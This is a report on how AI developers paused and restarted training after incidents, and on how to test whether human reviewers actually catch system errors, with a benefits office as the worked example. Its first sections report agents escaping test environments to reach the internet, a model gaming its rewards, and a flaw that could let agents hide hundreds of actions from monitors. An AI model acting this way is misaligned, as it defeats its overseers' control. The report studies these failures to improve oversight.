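### How Anthropic paused and restarted

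Anthropic's three incidents happened in a test environment run by another company, which had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the terms on which the tests and training resumed.

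Outside testers must normally close the test environment off from the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should confirm that the task has a solution, since agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around it. They also have to tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run so they can end it if the model oversteps. By 31 August these tests and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had a better monitor.

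Anthropic had tried a stricter procedure in April, when it froze all changes to its model training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to use. But the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

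In February it had also undone part of a training run after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. It went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training environments before continuing. The benefits office can also reverse a bad update if it keeps the previous version and knows when the problem began.

Tests before a restart can miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of problems as severe as those in July, and it has since added tests aimed at them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and said the delay would last longer if security had not improved enough by January. He said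 no incident had caused this delay.

### Who approves the restart

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to restart. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, did examine some of OpenAI's defences, each sending one researcher to work inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

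The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the changes, so it could not have served as approval for either restart. The nonprofits gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The summary appeared on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents.

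Aviation and driverless cars work differently, because a regulator can forbid the operator to continue.

| What stopped | Who had to approve the restart | Time stopped | Main conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | The US aviation regulator, for US flights | 20 months | Software that compares two sensors, and new pilot training | The aircraft returned to service |
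| Cruise's driverless cars in California, October 2023 | State regulators | Permanently | Proof that the cars were safe to operate | Cruise never regained its permits |
| OpenAI's training after the July attack | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Isolation, limits on internet access and monitoring | A model reached the internet on 20 September |
| OpenAI's training after 20 September | OpenAI | 11 days | Attempted break-outs, repairs and no internet access | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |
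| Anthropic's riskier training | Anthropic | Several weeks | A new monitor, and manual review of some environments | Most of it resumed by 31 August |

The longer stops don't prove that regulators make better decisions. The 737 MAX crashes had killed hundreds of people, while nobody reported injuries from the agents, and redesigning an aircraft takes longer than changing a network. The aviation regulator had also certified the MAX before the crashes, with Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react largely unchallenged. Outside approval adds little if the authority relies on the operator's own tests.

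A company also knows its system best and can fix it fastest. But when it approves its own restart, it bears all the losses from waiting and only part of the harm from another failure. OpenAI said its new standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, while Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. OpenAI's second pause shows that a company can stop voluntarily despite that pressure, but the next company might not, or its managers might not wait long enough. At a minimum, someone outside the company should verify the repairs before the restart and be free to publish whether they worked.

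Amodei has proposed a federal law, not yet enacted, that would require risk assessments before each new round of training, and tests by government agencies or licensed auditors. A regulator could then block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

### Restart conditions for the benefits office

At the benefits office, the head of claims should not approve the restart alone, because the growing queue gives her a reason to hurry. She could share the decision with an auditor from outside her department. They might agree on these conditions:

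- Staff can reproduce the error with the old version of the system and a stored claim, and the repaired version handles the same claim correctly.
- In a fresh sample of 100 claims from people with two jobs, the repaired system gets no more than five wrong. About 55 would be wrong if the fault were still there, and about two if it were gone.
- In a sample of 600 claims of all kinds, it gets no more than 17 wrong.
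- The office has written to everyone in the affected group and paid those in urgent need.

The larger sample is needed because the repair may have broken something else. A system with its usual error rate of 2% would pass this test about 94% of the time, while one with a 4% rate would pass less than 10% of the time. With only 300 claims and a limit of ten errors, the worse system would pass about a third of the time. If two people read each of the 700 claims without seeing the system's answer, the check takes 140 hours, slightly more than one reviewer works in a month.

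The office can then restart in stages. For the first two weeks, the system might only draft recommendations. Next it could renew 15 housing benefits a day by itself, and return to the full 150 after a month of good weekly checks. If a check finds too many errors, the system goes back to drafting, and the office has to find out which other renewals are wrong.

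## Testing whether the oversight works

The restart conditions at the benefits office test the repaired system, but not whether the reviewers would catch the next fault. Suppose one reviewer reads each claim for six minutes, while another opens it, looks at her phone for six minutes and clicks "approve". Because the system is right 98% of the time, both leave a log full of approvals with plausible timestamps. To tell them apart, the office has to create situations where they would act differently.

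### What a checklist misses

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking oversight against the AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items based on Article 14, such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. An empirical test measures whether overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately over a set period of work. The reviewer with the phone could pass the checklist but would fail the empirical test.

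Checklists take little effort and reveal some real gaps, such as a missing stop button. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions that help providers of hiring systems collect evidence. But no list is complete, because an auditor could always add a more specific item, such as a maximum length for an overseer's shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend it afterwards as the best one possible.

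Empirical tests need people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest testing where a checklist gives no clear result. That may be too lenient, since a checklist would give a clear but wrong result for the reviewer with the phone.

### Seeded errors

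A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place among real cases. Airports have long used seeded errors in baggage screening, with a method called Threat Image Projection. The EDPS's guidance on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), explains that the software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure how often its screeners catch them.

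The benefits office could take closed claims with known answers, change the names, reverse the decisions and mix them into the day's work. It should also include some correct decisions that look suspicious, to see whether reviewers overturn them. The office must not send letters or payments for these claims, whatever the reviewer decides. It is fairest to tell reviewers that these tests happen, but not when.

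A few planted errors are enough to expose someone who isn't reading. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has a 1% chance of missing five in a row. The vendor that planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding sessions used the same method, with one command per tester.

The result depends on which errors the office plants. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 57%. If four in five of the system's real errors were misapplied rules, the catch rate for real errors would be about 41%. The office should therefore plant each type of error in the same proportion as it finds in its monthly random samples.

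Seeding works only where people agree on the right answer. The office can plant a payslip from the wrong person, but it can't use seeding to test borderline judgments about whether a claimant had a good reason for filing late.

### How many errors a test needs

To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a test needs this many errors:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 errors. If the office relied on natural errors, which make up 2% of decisions, it would have to check about 4,600 claims to find 92. Two independent readings of each claim would take 920 hours, about seven months of one reviewer's time. Reading 92 seeded claims takes about nine hours, plus the time to prepare them.

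The office should spread the seeded errors over three months. Its reviewers read decisions on 1,500 uncertain claims a month, and about 120 of those decisions are wrong. If the office adds 31 seeded errors a month, the share of wrong decisions rises from 8% to about 10%, which reviewers will hardly notice. If it adds all 92 in one week, more than a quarter of that week's decisions will be wrong. Reviewers will probably become more suspicious, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch.

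The margin of 10 points applies to the team as a whole. Each of the three reviewers sees about 31 seeded errors, so their individual results could be off by 17 points. Halving the team's margin to 5 points would take four times as many seeded errors, about 369.

A smaller test can be enough to decide whether to keep the review. On the office's earlier figures, reviewing uncertain claims stops being worthwhile if the catch rate falls below about 18%. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 39% and 81%, which is above that threshold. The office needs the larger test to detect changes in the catch rate. Two tests with 92 seeded errors each have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%.

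### Second reviews and the result without the reviewer

Seeded errors are artificial, so the office also needs to know what its reviewers miss in real claims. It can find out by having a second person review the same claims without knowing the first reviewer's answers. The EDPS describes this as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that it limits bias from the first judgment. In the sequential form, the second person reviews the first one's decision. The EDPS considers this form well suited to administrative work where there is time to deliberate. However, it is less useful for measuring what reviewers miss, because the second person already knows the first answer.

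Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 uncertain claims, and a third person removes their mistaken objections. Each reviewer is left with 24 real errors, 14 of which both found. Each reviewer therefore caught 14 of the other's 24, which suggests a catch rate of about 58%. At that rate, the claims would contain about 41 errors, including seven that both reviewers missed. With so few errors, the estimated catch rate could be off by 20 percentage points.

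The method also assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both learned the same wrong rule, they will miss the same errors and seem more accurate than they are. Michigan's staff could have agreed about averaged wages and still accused innocent people. Seeding errors avoids this problem because the office already knows the answers.

Neither test shows whether the review does more good than harm. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes comparing outcomes under oversight with the outcomes there would have been without it. The office can do this with little extra work if it records the system's answer before the reviewer acts. It needs to compare outcomes only for the claims where she changes that answer, because the rest would have turned out the same without her.

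If reviewers catch 60% of the errors and needlessly reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they change the decisions on about 86 of the 1,500 uncertain claims. The office can mix these with 86 unchanged ones so that the second readers can't tell which decisions a colleague overturned. Two blind readings of all 172 take about 34 hours. If 72 of the changes were right and 14 were wrong, the review removed a net 58 errors.

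This shortcut fails when a person's action changes what happens next. If a driver takes the wheel, for example, nobody knows what the car would have done otherwise. A company then needs a trial that randomly assigns some simulator runs to the system with an overseer and others to the system alone. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems must pass.

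A trial of human oversight has to measure how the system performs on its own. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not improve their accuracy, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The experiment is good evidence on whether the score helped people decide, but to test oversight, researchers would also need to know how the algorithm performed without human involvement.

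Tests should measure the final decision as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem, because a reviewer may know that an income figure is wrong and still replace it with another wrong figure. Walter describes an experiment in which an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both identification of the bias and the decisions.

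### Drills and test requests

A stop drill should measure the time from the start of the fault until the system reaches a safe state. Knight Capital spent most of its 45 minutes finding out what to switch off, and a drill that starts the clock when someone reaches for the button would leave that time out. The benefits office can plant a fault in a test copy of the system without warning staff. The drill ends when no more letters are going out and every payment is either complete or not started.

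Even after ten successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same easy drill also reveals little about hard cases, so the office should try one in the evening, one with the head of claims away and one with a frozen screen. A test copy may lack the real link to the bank, so staff should also practise holding a real payment file on a quiet day.

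The 737 MAX crashes showed that a timed takeover drill should reproduce the whole failure. Testers should record the slowest correct responses as well as the average. A drill that begins with an alarm tests whether people can respond once they know there is a problem, but not whether they would notice a silent failure.

To test the opt-out, the office can have people pose as claimants and ask for a caseworker by phone, on paper and at the counter. They record whether they succeed, how long it takes and whether anyone discourages them. The office then checks its logs to see whether a caseworker decided the claim without the system's recommendation. Finance staff need a list of the fictional claims so they can block any payment.

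About 60 test requests are enough to estimate a success rate near 80% to within 10 points. Unlike the airport survey, which relied on volunteers, this test doesn't attract people with a grievance. But the testers already know about the opt-out, so the office still has to ask ordinary claimants whether they know about it.

### Why common indicators mislead

Managers often prefer indicators that their software already records. Each has at least two explanations.

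| Indicator | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The system is nearly always right | The reviewer approves everything | Catch rate on seeded errors |
| Long review times | She reads carefully | She leaves the file open or finds it confusing | Seeded errors and a record of the documents she opens |
| High agreement between reviewers | Both are right | Both approve everything or share a mistake | Claims with known answers |
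| A short time to stop | Staff are well prepared | They knew about the drill, or the clock started late | Unannounced drills timed from the start of the fault |

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. As with the benefits reviewers, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations. The auditors would need to know how many of the accepted ones were wrong.

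Reviewers can have a normal override rate and still do poor work. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and reverse 1% of the right decisions would override 218 claims, correcting 120 errors and adding 98 new ones. A reviewer who overrode 218 claims at random would have the same override rate, but she would correct about four errors and add about 214.

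Agreement rates barely distinguish careful reviewers from those who override claims at random. Two careful reviewers working independently would agree on about 97.1% of claims, and two random overriders would agree on 95.7%. Nearly all the agreement comes from the many claims that both reviewers approve. The office learns more by looking only at claims that at least one of the two overturned.

### The Dagstuhl template

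To decide what to test, an organisation needs a record of what each person is supposed to notice and do. In the template by Gaube and colleagues, organisations describe the task, the AI system, its users and the overseers, and then how the overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. In one of their worked examples, an AI system trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded job interviews and scores applicants' suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

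| Layer of oversight | Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, audio quality, and accents or dialects that may affect one applicant's score | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures, and shifts in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
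| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a remedy |

The hiring manager's duty to protect applicants from bad scores conflicts with her need to fill the job quickly. The example includes the risk that problems could go undetected when there are many applications and little time. It also leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training and discretion, so two managers could treat the same poor recording differently.

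The template has a place for measurable results of oversight, such as a lower error rate, but Gaube and colleagues let users leave items out, and the hiring example gives no results. A company could test the oversight by planting errors. It could add background noise to recordings of strong applicants who had consented, let the system score them, and count how often the hiring manager overrode a wrongly low score. If she accepts most of these scores, a completed template gives applicants little protection.

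### The EDPS guidance and the European standard

The EDPS wants regular external audits of the operators as well as the system. Auditors should examine how far operators defer to the system, whether they judge a case before seeing its output, and whether they have enough time and information. They should also check whether the organisation's culture lets staff challenge the system. The guidance includes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate people through oversight roles and publish the results of empirical tests.

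The EDPS is more cautious about sampling, because a review of past decisions may find harm only after it has happened, and people outside the sample may never learn about an error in their own case. It therefore recommends representative samples and closer checks where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It sets no minimum rate for catching errors, but calls for standard measures of oversight performance.

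A European standard, EN 18229-3, could supply them. Some documents, including a guideline by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), refer to it as EN 18229-1, but human oversight has moved to Part 3 of the series. Part 1 now covers only logging, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Germany's standards body, DIN, published an English draft of Part 3 in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

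According to DIN, the draft has a clause on testing for automation bias and others on reaction time, overload, overrides and reaching a safe state. Another covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. These clauses make the draft more specific than Article 14. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight.

Once the European Commission officially cites a finished standard, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. A weak testing clause could therefore let a provider pass without showing that anyone catches errors. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, while the EDPS also addresses deployers. Even if a provider tests its screen on rested volunteers, the benefits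 office still has to test its own reviewers on a normal working day.

### Green's argument and the replies

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies assume, such as judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes. He argued that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results. Gaube and colleagues cite Green when they warn that having overseers may create an illusion of control.

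Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, the benefits office would have to publish its test results before using the system to decide any claims.

Walter accepts that oversight often fails but objects to abandoning it. He cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people in a real workplace overruled many of an algorithm's wrong recommendations. But Green's proposal allows oversight that an agency can support with evidence, so the two disagree less than Walter suggests. Walter wants mandatory tests for every high-risk use, including by private companies. The AI Act as adopted requires effective oversight but does not require such tests.

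They also leave open what should happen after a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm, while the article in The Parliament Magazine proposes holding back a biased system if overseers can't prevent the bias. The right answer depends on how well the system performs without reviewers. If it gets 2% of claims wrong and reviewers raise the error rate to 5.7%, as in the earlier example, claimants are better off without the review, provided that they can appeal. If it wrongly refuses self-employed people and reviewers don't notice, removing the reviewers won't prevent those refusals, so the office should stop using the system for those claims.

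Cost is a serious objection for small organisations. Langer and colleagues worry that unclear requirements will be hardest on businesses that can't afford a compliance department. A benefits office can afford to test 92 seeded claims, but a firm that hires five people a year could never run such a test without its overseers noticing. Firms that use the same system could pool their results, or the provider could test overseers from several customers together.

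*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough tests of many-step tasks cost more than most deployers can afford. A test before deployment therefore covers only a small part of what overseers will face, so deployers have good reason to keep testing while the agent is in use. Reviewing only the final outputs doesn't reliably reveal an agent's errors, which is a good reason to plant errors in its intermediate steps too. Still, if overseers fail even a small test, the deployer has no reason to expect them to do better in real work.

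Good test results also don't show whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, which is Green's first question. Perfect checking would not have made Robodebt's debts lawful. The EDPS similarly argues that authorities should prohibit systems that violate the law or fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them.
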